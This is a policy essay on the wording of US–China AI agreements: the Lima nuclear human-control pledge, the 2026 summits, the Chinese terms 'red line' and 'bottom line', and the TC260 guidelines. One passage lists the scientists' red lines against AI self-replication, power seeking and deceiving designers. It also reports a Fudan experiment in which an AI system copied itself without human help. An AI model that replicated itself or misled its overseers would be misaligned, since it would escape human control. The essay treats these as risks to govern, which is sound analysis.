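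Conventional weapons can cause a nuclear crisis too. If an autonomous drone destroyed an enemy's nuclear command post with a conventional explosive, neither text would clearly apply, because the attacker would not have used a nuclear weapon. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) lists such attacks among the ways AI could provoke nuclear retaliation.

The Seoul text is less demanding than it looks, though, because each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical". Su and colleagues observe that states have not clearly defined which actions need human oversight. Having an officer watch a screen while software sorts radar signals might count as "involvement".

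A drafter also could not repair the Lima wording just by adding "nuclear command, control and communications". According to Su and colleagues, China uses that term mainly for the software and applications in technical control systems. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. The phrase would therefore oblige the United States to cover more than China would have to.

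The narrow wording probably suited Beijing. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the nuclear capabilities that China is building. AI could help with all three, and the Lima statement does not restrict its use in any of them. The statement does not restrict the US armed forces in these areas either, but they remain subject to Washington's broader policy.

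### One meeting, two readouts

The American readout has a three-sentence paragraph on AI. The first sentence covers the dialogue between the two governments, their support for each other's UN resolutions, the risks of AI systems, AI safety, international cooperation and "AI for good for all". The second contains only the nuclear pledge. According to the third, both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

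The Chinese-language readout covers AI in one long sentence. It says that the two presidents had held a candid dialogue on AI governance and co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and that they affirmed the need for more cooperation and for AI that is good and benefits everyone. The sentence ends with human control over nuclear weapons and does not mention the risks of AI systems or AI safety, which the American readout puts first.

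The corresponding sentence of the Chinese readout also omits the pledge on military AI, which the White House published. This is odd because the pledge's phrase "prudent and responsible" is Beijing's own. China used it in its 2021 position paper at the UN and in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. People who advise using Beijing's words assume that Beijing's account of a meeting is more likely to include them, but this one did not.

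Xinhua, the state news agency, also published a two-sentence report in English, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). It mentions cooperation and "AI for good" before the nuclear pledge. The order by itself proves little, since the White House also put "AI for good" ahead of the nuclear sentence. The difference in emphasis is clearer in what each side presented as news. Sullivan told reporters that the nuclear pledge was an important step on AI safety and risk, while Xinhua's headline was about cooperation and did not mention nuclear weapons.

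Xinhua's English report also refers to "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government's readout includes the phrase "instead of AI". It makes the pledge clearer, because the American sentence omits the alternative to human control. The report appeared on the website of China's State Council, so a drafter could reasonably propose the phrase as wording that Beijing has already allowed to be published.

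The Chinese text of the pledge is ambiguous. It says that the two sides should maintain 由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The usual reading, which matches the English, is that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the phrase can also be read as "maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". "Decision" would then mean a policy that each government has already adopted, and human control would extend to the use of the weapons generally. The context and Xinhua's English version both support the usual reading, and nothing suggests that the ambiguity was deliberate.

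Back-translation, in which a second translator puts the Chinese text into English without seeing the original, would probably have exposed the problem. A clearer Chinese sentence would have been 使用核武器的决定必须由人类作出 ("the decision to use nuclear weapons must be made by humans").

### Why China agreed

Neither government has published a record of the negotiation, and Sullivan declined to explain Beijing's reasons. The best available way to infer them is to compare Lima with the two earlier occasions when China did not agree.

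| | Woodside, November 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | Lima, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text used "human control" | Proposed text not public | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Proposed text not public | All critical actions | The decision only |
| Setting | Two presidents | Nearly 100 countries | Two presidents |
| Binding or verified | No | No | No |
| Biden's position | Seeking re-election | Not running | Two months left in office |
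| China agreed | No | No | Yes |

Familiar wording cannot fully explain why Chinese officials approved the Lima sentence, because they did not approve the Seoul text, which also said "human control". Six months before Seoul, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already said that countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. The phrase may still have made the Lima sentence easier to approve.

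China probably would not have agreed to a pledge that required verification, since no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners inspect the software in its command posts. But Beijing could also have had an unverified pledge in Seoul or, by all accounts, at Woodside, so the lack of verification also does not explain why it agreed in November 2024 and not on the two earlier occasions.

The setting may have mattered more. Saalman describes the REAIM summits as Western-driven, even with South Korea as a host. In Seoul, China would have been one of many signatories to a text that repeated an American, British and French formula, whereas in Lima Xi made the statement as the American president's equal. But the two presidents had also met at Woodside, and that meeting produced no such statement.

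Biden's approaching departure is the hardest explanation to test. Xi could do a departing president a favor while giving up little, and the Chinese readout records a shared wish for a "smooth transition" (平稳过渡) in relations. But if Beijing had wanted something in return for the pledge, it had good reason to save the pledge for Donald Trump, who had won the election eleven days earlier. Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

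MacCarthy and Schonander have a simpler account, in which each government already intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons for its own reasons and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". Sullivan's remark that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI fits this account. So does the view of Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan, China analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, in May 2024 that Beijing already agreed with Washington about the norm.

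If that is right, Beijing's long delay in saying so needs an explanation. Chan expected reluctance because of other disputes over nuclear doctrine, above all Washington's refusal to promise "no first use". China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it wants the United States to make the same promise and reduce its stockpile. Beijing cares less about whether a human orders a first strike than about whether the United States reserves the right to order one. China may therefore have held back an easy statement in the hope of trading it for a harder one. If so, it got little in return, since neither the American readout nor the AI sentence in the Chinese one mentions no first use.

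MacCarthy and Schonander's account leaves out the wording, which the negotiators must also have settled. The United States had spent two years promoting a pledge of human control over every critical action, but in Lima it accepted one that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to change its behavior, but China avoided a commitment on early warning and execution that it had refused to make in Seoul.

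China probably accepted this sentence because it described what China already meant to do and covered little else. That is an inference from three cases, and the text proposed at Woodside might overturn it. It still limits what a drafter can claim from Lima, which is good evidence that Beijing will sometimes restate its own policy alongside an American president but poor evidence that the right words will persuade it to accept a new restriction.

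### What the two governments did with the wording

By July 2026, all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association. But the United States and China have each gone back to their own wording.

The US defense authorization act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The act concerns execution, which the Lima sentence does not cover. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing such decisions. American policy therefore still covers more than the Lima statement and has continued under a new president, though its wording comes from the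 2022 review.

China's main text since Lima is the November 2025 white paper on arms control. It calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, which is close to the 2021 wording. Its official English version also adds a new term, "human primacy". Saalman regards the wording as a return to a broader formula that no longer singles out nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association cites the same passage in its summary of China's commitments on nuclear weapons, and "relevant weapons systems" could include nuclear ones.

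Saalman's reading is more persuasive because officials tend to repeat set phrases. If the leadership had turned the Lima wording into a set phrase, officials would probably have repeated it in the government's principal document on arms control a year later, but they used the older wording. The general phrase "human control" is settled in Chinese official language, but its nuclear version apparently is not.

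Neither government has published a definition of "human control" as used in the Lima statement. Saalman writes that what China means by the term remains unclear. American policy is clearer about nuclear weapons but uses a different standard, "human judgment", for conventional ones. She thinks this difference could cause confusion over missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Its director, Kimball, said much the same in September.

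The two governments had little chance to improve on the statement because their talks had stopped. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed as of May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Both governments declined to sign the declaration of the next REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Thirty-five countries did sign, according to RealClearWire (2026).

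### The 2026 summits

Several analysts hoped that Trump and Xi would renew the pledge. Before the May summit in Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders could reaffirm it "and perhaps go further". Kimball wanted their September summit in Washington to start high-level talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

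At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The ministry reports this, along with "people-centered" and other official phrases, as Xi's own position. The ministry's list of what the two sides settled, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not mention human control of AI, either for nuclear weapons or in general. Its item on AI contains a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

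Quotations in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the White House described the AI item in nearly the same words, except that it wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The two governments could thus agree on a text about AI that dealt with procedure.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was again a call by Xi, and the agreement Xinhua records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

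The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he worded it differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

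The first commitment would apply to every military decision in which AI plays a part, including a single drone's choice of target, while the second would apply only to major operations. A human could satisfy the second by approving the start of a campaign that machines then carried out. Both are broader than the Lima statement because they go beyond nuclear weapons. But both use "involved", which is weaker than "control", because an officer who receives a copy of the machine's plan is involved in some sense. Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is stricter, but he did not explain what would count as major.

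Xinhua's account reports Xi's general call to keep AI under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The omission has at least two possible explanations. The presidents may have expressed similar views in conversation, which Bessent then described as an agreement, or they may have agreed on a principle that Beijing preferred not to publish. The second would be a little surprising, because an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI would match China's public position and give Xi a result to announce.

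The Shenzhen agreement therefore rests on Bessent's account, and his two versions do not match. A proposal that builds on the agreement should attribute it to Bessent and ask both governments to confirm the wording. The Lima sentence is much narrower, but both governments published it, so a drafter can quote it to either of them.

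## "Bottom lines", red lines and guardrails

In the Chinese readout that contains the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang also write that Xi told Biden neither country may challenge red lines (红线) or bottom lines (底线). He called China's own red lines, which include Taiwan, the most important guardrails of the relationship. Western researchers also write about red lines and guardrails, but they usually mean limits on what an AI system may do. If a drafter chooses these words because both governments use them, Chinese officials could read the clause as referring to Taiwan.

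### The two meanings of "bottom line"

In Chinese official language, a bottom line can be a minimum that everyone must maintain. For example, Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called on all countries to uphold "a bottom line of prudence" in military AI at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This wording lets each government judge for itself what is prudent.

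"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) means preparing for the worst case, and Xi usually adds that officials should work for the best result. In China's 2021 ethics code for AI, an expert committee under the science ministry asked managers to "enhance bottom-line thinking and risk awareness", study the potential risks of AI and set up early warning. At a meeting in May 2023, the Party's National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called for both bottom-line thinking and better governance of AI security.

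This second meaning suits a proposal about catastrophic risk better. A draft could say that each government, applying bottom-line thinking, will plan for an AI system that its operators cannot stop. An official could approve that sentence without agreeing that such a system is likely, whereas "existential risk" invites an argument about probability. But planning for the worst case does not forbid anyone from causing it, so a drafter who wants a prohibition has to write one separately. Beijing may also have a different worst case in mind. At Xi's January 2019 session on bottom-line thinking for senior officials, politics and ideology came before technology in the list of dangers.

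Translation can also obscure the term 底线 ("bottom line"). The official English version of Xi's remarks in Lima translates it as "paramount principles". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written in English, uses both "bottom lines" and "safety baselines", and the second probably corresponds to 安全底线. In everyday English, "the bottom line is" often just means "in short".

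### Warnings, limits and triggers

A red line is a warning to others, who can expect a response if they cross it. The phrase is not always hostile in Chinese. Beijing has long treated 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of farmland as a red line, as a warning to local officials who might build on the land.

A guardrail limits one's own conduct, or the conduct of both sides in a relationship. The Biden administration used the word for measures to stop competition with China from turning into conflict, and Beijing disliked the term. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, said Washington really wanted China not to hit back when attacked. He added that no guardrails would prevent a crash if the United States kept speeding down the wrong road.

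Chinese academics now use the word "guardrail" freely about AI. *Building Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (2026), from Peking University's iGCU, describes the university's research project on a global consensus on AI guardrails. Trump said after the May 2026 summit that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and used the word again after their November meeting. But Bessent also said in May that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then spread them to the world. The Fudan University researchers took this as an ambition to compete over norms, so the word is still partly associated with the United States.

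A technical threshold (阈值) is a measured value that triggers an action. Under the US executive order of June 2026, a classified test of cyber capabilities determines whether a system is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer has done nothing wrong, but, as Asia Society explains, the government encourages the developer to hand the system over for up to 30 days of evaluation before release.

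| Term | What it does | A sentence that uses the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Fixes a minimum | Operators must always be able to shut the system down. |
| Bottom-line thinking | Prepares for the worst case | Each government will plan for a system that nobody can shut down. |
| Red line | Warns another party | We will respond to any AI-run attack on our power grid. |
| Guardrail | Limits one's own conduct, or both sides' | Neither government will give advanced AI models to armed groups. |
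| Threshold | Triggers an action | A model that passes this cyber test goes to a government laboratory before release. |

Western writers often mix the last three. Chatham House proposes red lines that states would agree on before a crisis, but these work as thresholds, because crossing one would set off prepared crisis measures. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), experts discuss "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds", a phrase that combines a prohibition with the test for it. An English reader can follow this, but a translator has to decide whether the term means a prohibition or a trigger for a procedure.

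### Xi's four red lines

The hardest case is the list of four red lines that Xi gave Biden in Lima. According to Han and Yang, they are the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. Xi called them guardrails, a word Biden's aides had used to mean restraint by both governments. He meant subjects on which the United States should leave China alone.

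The fourth red line bears directly on AI. At the same meeting, Xi said that no country may deprive another of its legitimate right to develop in order to keep its own lead, or stretch the idea of national security to justify restrictions. Biden would have understood this to include advanced chips, even without Xi mentioning them. When reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about AI in February 2025, he also complained of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Global Times, a Party newspaper. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports that Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 also combined a call for global AI governance with criticism of American curbs on sharing technology.

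In May 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a similar list as the "bottom line" when explaining "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", the new official name for relations between China and the United States. He said both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's social systems, core interests and right to development (transcript in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982 are the founding texts of the relationship and deal largely with Taiwan. In the third, Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales to the island gradually. An American who hears "the bottom line is" as a figure of speech could overlook these conditions.

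China has published a list of its red lines, and nuclear launch and engineered viruses are not on it. An American may have those dangers in mind when drafting an AI agreement with the sentence "The two sides will respect each other's red lines and bottom lines." If Washington later tightened its chip controls, Beijing could say that the US had broken the agreement by violating China's right to development. An American complaint about AI surveillance in Xinjiang could count as crossing the red line on human rights.

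The clause could also make AI talks conditional on Taiwan. Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It needed no such clause either time, so the risk already exists, but the clause would let Beijing present a suspension as enforcement of something Washington had signed.

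A drafter can avoid most of this by naming the forbidden act and leaving out the label. For example, a proposal can say "Neither government will allow an AI system to launch a nuclear weapon" without using the words "red line". If the label has to stay, the text should list the behaviors the label covers and state that it covers nothing else.

### The scientists' red lines

Chinese scientists have also signed red lines for AI, and theirs have nothing to do with Taiwan. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao (姚期智), Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤) started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford in October 2023. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five:

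- **Replication or improvement:** no system should have the ability to make copies of itself, or to upgrade itself, without "explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system that is equally able, or more so, also counts.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
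- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

Three of the five red lines forbid an ability, while the one on power seeking forbids an action. The difference matters because a system can have an ability for years without using it. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University announced that an AI system had copied itself without human help, as *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reported the following month. The researchers had arranged the test, so one could argue that a human approved the copying. But if the system could do it unaided, the first red line was crossed within a year of the Beijing meeting. The scientists at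 the meeting had written very little about what should happen after a crossing, though they had written a good deal about prevention.

The part about improvement is also hard to apply. AI companies already use AI to write code for their next models, and employees sign off on the results. If a quick signature counts as "approval and assistance", this line permits nearly everything short of fully automated AI development.

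The statement separately proposes thresholds of computing power or capability above which governments should register models and training runs. It says developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. It also says that access to global markets should depend on whether each country's rules meet a common standard, and that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety.

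Yao, Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed the text in Beijing. So did Yang Yaodong, who heads an alignment research group at Peking University, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Chinese press calls the text the "Beijing consensus" (北京共识), a name that English speakers may know better as a term for China's economic model. *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025), an article on the Global Times website, describes it as a call to put a 紧箍咒 on AI research and use. This is the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a golden band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. The metaphor is a good sign for drafters because it is about restraining AI and is clearly not a warning to Washington.

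The wording changed from one meeting to the next:

| Meeting | Main phrase in Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 不可容忍的风险 | intolerable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 红线 | red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 全球公共产品 | global public good |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 对齐与人类控制 | alignment and human control |
| London, April 2026 | 阈值 | thresholds |

The Oxford wording comes from Tsinghua AIR, the AI institute Zhang founded at Tsinghua University, and the Venice wording comes from the institute's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The Shanghai phrase is probably the most useful to a drafter because it places the technical Chinese word for alignment beside the official phrase for human control. Gu's article uses both in its headline.

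The London statement calls on governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact and not just voluntary promises. Its Chinese and English texts are in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists note that some advanced systems can already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. The statement does not mention red lines, and they do not explain why they dropped the older phrase. But a ban on having a capability is not much use once several companies sell it, while a threshold can still trigger testing and delayed release.

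### The Global Call and Beijing's response

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, no agreement was in sight. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners, according to the campaign's *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The Chinese supporters include Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had also signed the Oxford statement. In a separate paper, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines "to prevent AI-induced existential risks", so at least some Chinese scientists are comfortable with both Western terms, "red lines" and "existential risks".

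The Call leaves governments to set the exact lines. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gives the examples of AI that impersonates a human and AI that replicates itself. The campaign's own examples also include social scoring and mass surveillance. The last two concern what a government does with AI, while the Beijing statement is mainly about what the systems themselves can do. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise applies the term "red lines" to both human misuse and machine behavior.

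In a text meant for Beijing, a ban on self-replication is better kept separate from a ban on mass surveillance. The first implies no criticism of China, but the second will sound like a comment on China's political system, which is one of Xi's four red lines. A drafter who still wants the surveillance ban should quote UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and which China adopted along with every other member state.

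Official Chinese reactions to the scientists have been friendly and vague. Senior officials met the participants on the second day in Beijing and "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organizers' account. A Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. That is thin evidence, since the organizers do not name the officials, who could have been polite to prize-winning guests without endorsing their statement. No Chinese ministry appears to have since adopted the five red lines or replied publicly to the Global Call.

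### Should official talks define red lines now?

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, expects the new government dialogue to produce a "crisis management mechanism" rather than arms control. He thinks the two governments could use the talks to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use of AI by third parties such as terrorists.

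MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its conduct depend on the other's. They would not aim even for shared norms yet, though red lines might come up once the two sides have rebuilt "a minimum level of trust". MacCarthy's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites the Cold War precedent of Washington and Moscow working together on ways to verify arms control, such as satellite monitoring and inspections. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns against any binding commitments.

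Not all Chinese experts favor waiting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants China and the US to agree on red lines there. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists nuclear red lines as a subject for cooperation, but with conditions: China would not join "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", and AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Both views appear in aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

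The answer depends on whom a red line would bind, and Triolo's list mixes several kinds. Each government suspects the other of cyber operations and model theft. In Lima, Xi told Biden that there was no evidence for accusations of Chinese cyberattacks and that China was itself a victim. A negotiation over a red line for such attacks would start with that denial. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Triolo's own warning that publicly blaming Chinese progress on "illicit extraction" will make technical talks harder. A red line on model theft would be difficult to write without making that accusation. MacCarthy and Schonander are right to wait on these subjects.

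Terrorist misuse of AI is different because neither government has to admit anything to say that no AI system should help an extremist group design a pathogen. Governments also often build trust by keeping small promises, so waiting for trust first can delay it. Kimmel recommends starting with the most tractable areas, and terrorist misuse is probably one of them.

Even here, the two governments could agree on wording well before they could agree on a measurement. According to Asia Society, neither has an institution with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The American test for cyber capability is classified because the threshold could reveal what US agencies can do, so American officials could hardly disclose that threshold to their Chinese counterparts. A biological threshold might be easier to share, since neither country wants dangerous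 biological knowledge to spread.

Each government could therefore declare separately that it will keep AI from helping nonstate groups build biological weapons, and let experts set the threshold. MacCarthy and Schonander could probably accept that, since they regard the Lima statement, which each side made for its own reasons, as a possible model. The declaration would also establish one of Triolo's red lines, though it would be safer without the phrase "red line".

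## "People-centered" and "AI for good"

Chinese officials use "red lines" and "bottom lines" for limits on AI, and "people-centered" and "AI for good" for what it should achieve. Hardly anyone would object to either goal, and Western governments have signed statements with nearly the same English wording several times since 2023. But "people-centered" translates two different Chinese phrases, and "AI for good" includes a demand about who gets access to the technology.

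### Two Chinese phrases, one English translation

The first phrase, 以人为本, means roughly "taking human beings as the root". The word 人 can mean one person or humanity, so the phrase is close to the Western "human-centric". The second, 以人民为中心, means "taking the people as the center", and 人民 is the people as a political body. *Decoding China Dictionary* (Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to official Chinese terms, explains that "the people" has historically meant the classes that the Party claims to represent. Official language often equates the people's interests with the Party's.

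以人为本 appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese work on statecraft, as advice to a ruler who wants to dominate his rivals. The Party leadership adopted it in October 2003 under Hu Jintao, who wanted to correct a one-sided pursuit of economic growth. The second phrase is Xi's. The Central Committee endorsed "people-centered development thinking" in October 2015, and Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress listed it second among fourteen basic principles, after the Party's leadership over all work.

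Texts on AI ethics and diplomacy mostly use 以人为本. It appears in the 2021 ethics code, the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026, as printed in People's Daily (2026). Domestic planning is more likely to use Xi's own phrase, 以人民为中心. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan to spread AI through Chinese industry and government, uses that phrase in the same sentence as Xi Jinping Thought. The English text has "people-centered development thinking".

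English translations do not help a reader tell the terms apart. China Daily (2024) translated the principle China urged at a Shanghai conference as "people-oriented", and the newspaper has since used "human-centric". A drafter who means human beings in general should write 以人为本 in the Chinese text rather than leave the choice to a translator.

Even that is only a partial safeguard. In the 2021 code, the clause that opens with 以人为本 includes respect for human rights, then directs developers to put the public interest first. Bandurski and colleagues find that official Chinese usage blurs the distinctions between the individual, the people and the nationality, and values individuals largely for what they contribute to the nation.

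### What "AI for good" includes

"AI for good" (智能向善), literally "intelligence towards goodness", is the official phrase for directing AI towards beneficial ends, including development. It resembles "tech for good" (科技向善), which the internet company Tencent made part of its mission in 2019. China's Foreign Ministry paired "AI for good" with "people-centered" (以人为本) in a November 2022 position paper on AI ethics.

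The wording still varies a little. In Shanghai, Xi used 向上向善, which Fudan University translates as "for the positive and for good". He had used the same phrase in 2016 to describe the online culture the Party wants to cultivate, so "good" can refer to the content people read as well as to the behavior of AI systems.

In official Chinese texts, AI can fall short of "good" by harming people or by leaving them out. In its plan, the State Council calls AI an international public good and promises to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. A few lines later, it says it wants AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) ties AI to the UN's development goals for 2030. Chinese officials often add 普惠, "benefiting everyone", which is translated as "for all".

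Western safety policy usually handles access separately from safety, and sometimes treats it as part of the risk, since wider access to a powerful model means more people could misuse it. An American might read "AI for good" as a promise to prevent harm, while a Chinese official will probably also read it as a promise to share AI.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has held a summit in Geneva under the name "AI for Good" since 2017. Companies, researchers and UN bodies meet there to find uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals, such as flood warnings or cheaper diagnosis of disease. A drafter can fairly cite the summit as evidence that the English phrase is UN vocabulary and not a Chinese import. But the ITU uses the phrase to identify helpful projects, while Beijing applies it to AI as a whole and to how countries treat one another.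 An American chip restriction can therefore violate "AI for good" in the Chinese sense even if it doesn't affect any of the projects the ITU has in mind.

### The 2026 guidelines

TC260, the standards committee behind the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, turned both phrases into guidance on 19 May 2026 with its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. The drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek (Jiang and Shi, *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*, 2026). The public had little time to comment, as the draft was dated 17 April and comments were due by 26 April (Lexis China, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, 2026).

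TC260 also published an official interpretation, which was translated into English by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists nine principles. The first is human well-being, which TC260 explains as "Intelligence for Good" and a people-centered approach. The others, in order, are respect for life, fairness, risk management, openness, privacy, human control, cooperation in governance, and shared benefits, which TC260 explains as "Rejecting Monopolies".

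Everyone has to maintain human control, prevent misuse of data and pay attention to vulnerable groups. Beyond that minimum, the advice depends on the reader's role:

- **Developers** should avoid judging a system by performance figures alone, keep it transparent and controllable, and make its workings traceable.
- **Service providers** should let people opt out, collect no more data than they need and prepare for emergency intervention.
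- **Users** should obey the law and use AI in moderation. Jiang and Shi add that they should treat it as a tool and not let it replace their relationships with other people.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve small loans. Finance is one of the fields that TC260 singles out. The developer should consider more than repayment rates, for example whether the system unfairly rejects older applicants. The bank should let customers refuse the automated service and let an employee step in when it goes wrong. An inspector could check most of these duties, but the official interpretation does not specify how many unfair rejections would be too many.

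The guidelines have little legal force. TC260 calls them a "principle-based and reference technical document", and SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains that they create no new rules. A company that ignores the advice on opting out breaks the law only if another law already requires the same thing. But following the guidelines is an easy way to lower the risk of trouble with regulators, who can also use them as a reference.

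A separate pilot guideline on ethics review probably matters more to companies, because the industry ministry and nine other government departments issued it. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) describes it as a framework for reviewing the ethics of AI technology. The pilot guideline is the first place to look for a foreign drafter who wants somebody in China to check a system.

SESEC also concludes that the TC260 guidelines put national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being. The nine principles, however, begin with human well-being and "Life Above All Else". SESEC may still be right about how officials would apply the principles, because the list does not specify which principle takes priority when two conflict.

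### What Western governments have already signed

| Text | Similar words | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "human-centric", "for the good of all" | Opening paragraph |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | "human-centric" | Preamble |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | "human-centric", "people-centred", "artificial intelligence for good for all" | Preamble |
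| White House readout from Lima, November 2024 | "AI for good for all" | Summary of the talks |

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted. The declaration uses the term "human-centric", and it also warns of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models and of problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Beijing has therefore already accepted a text, though a non-binding one, that uses "alignment" in its Western technical sense, which weakens the case for always removing the word.

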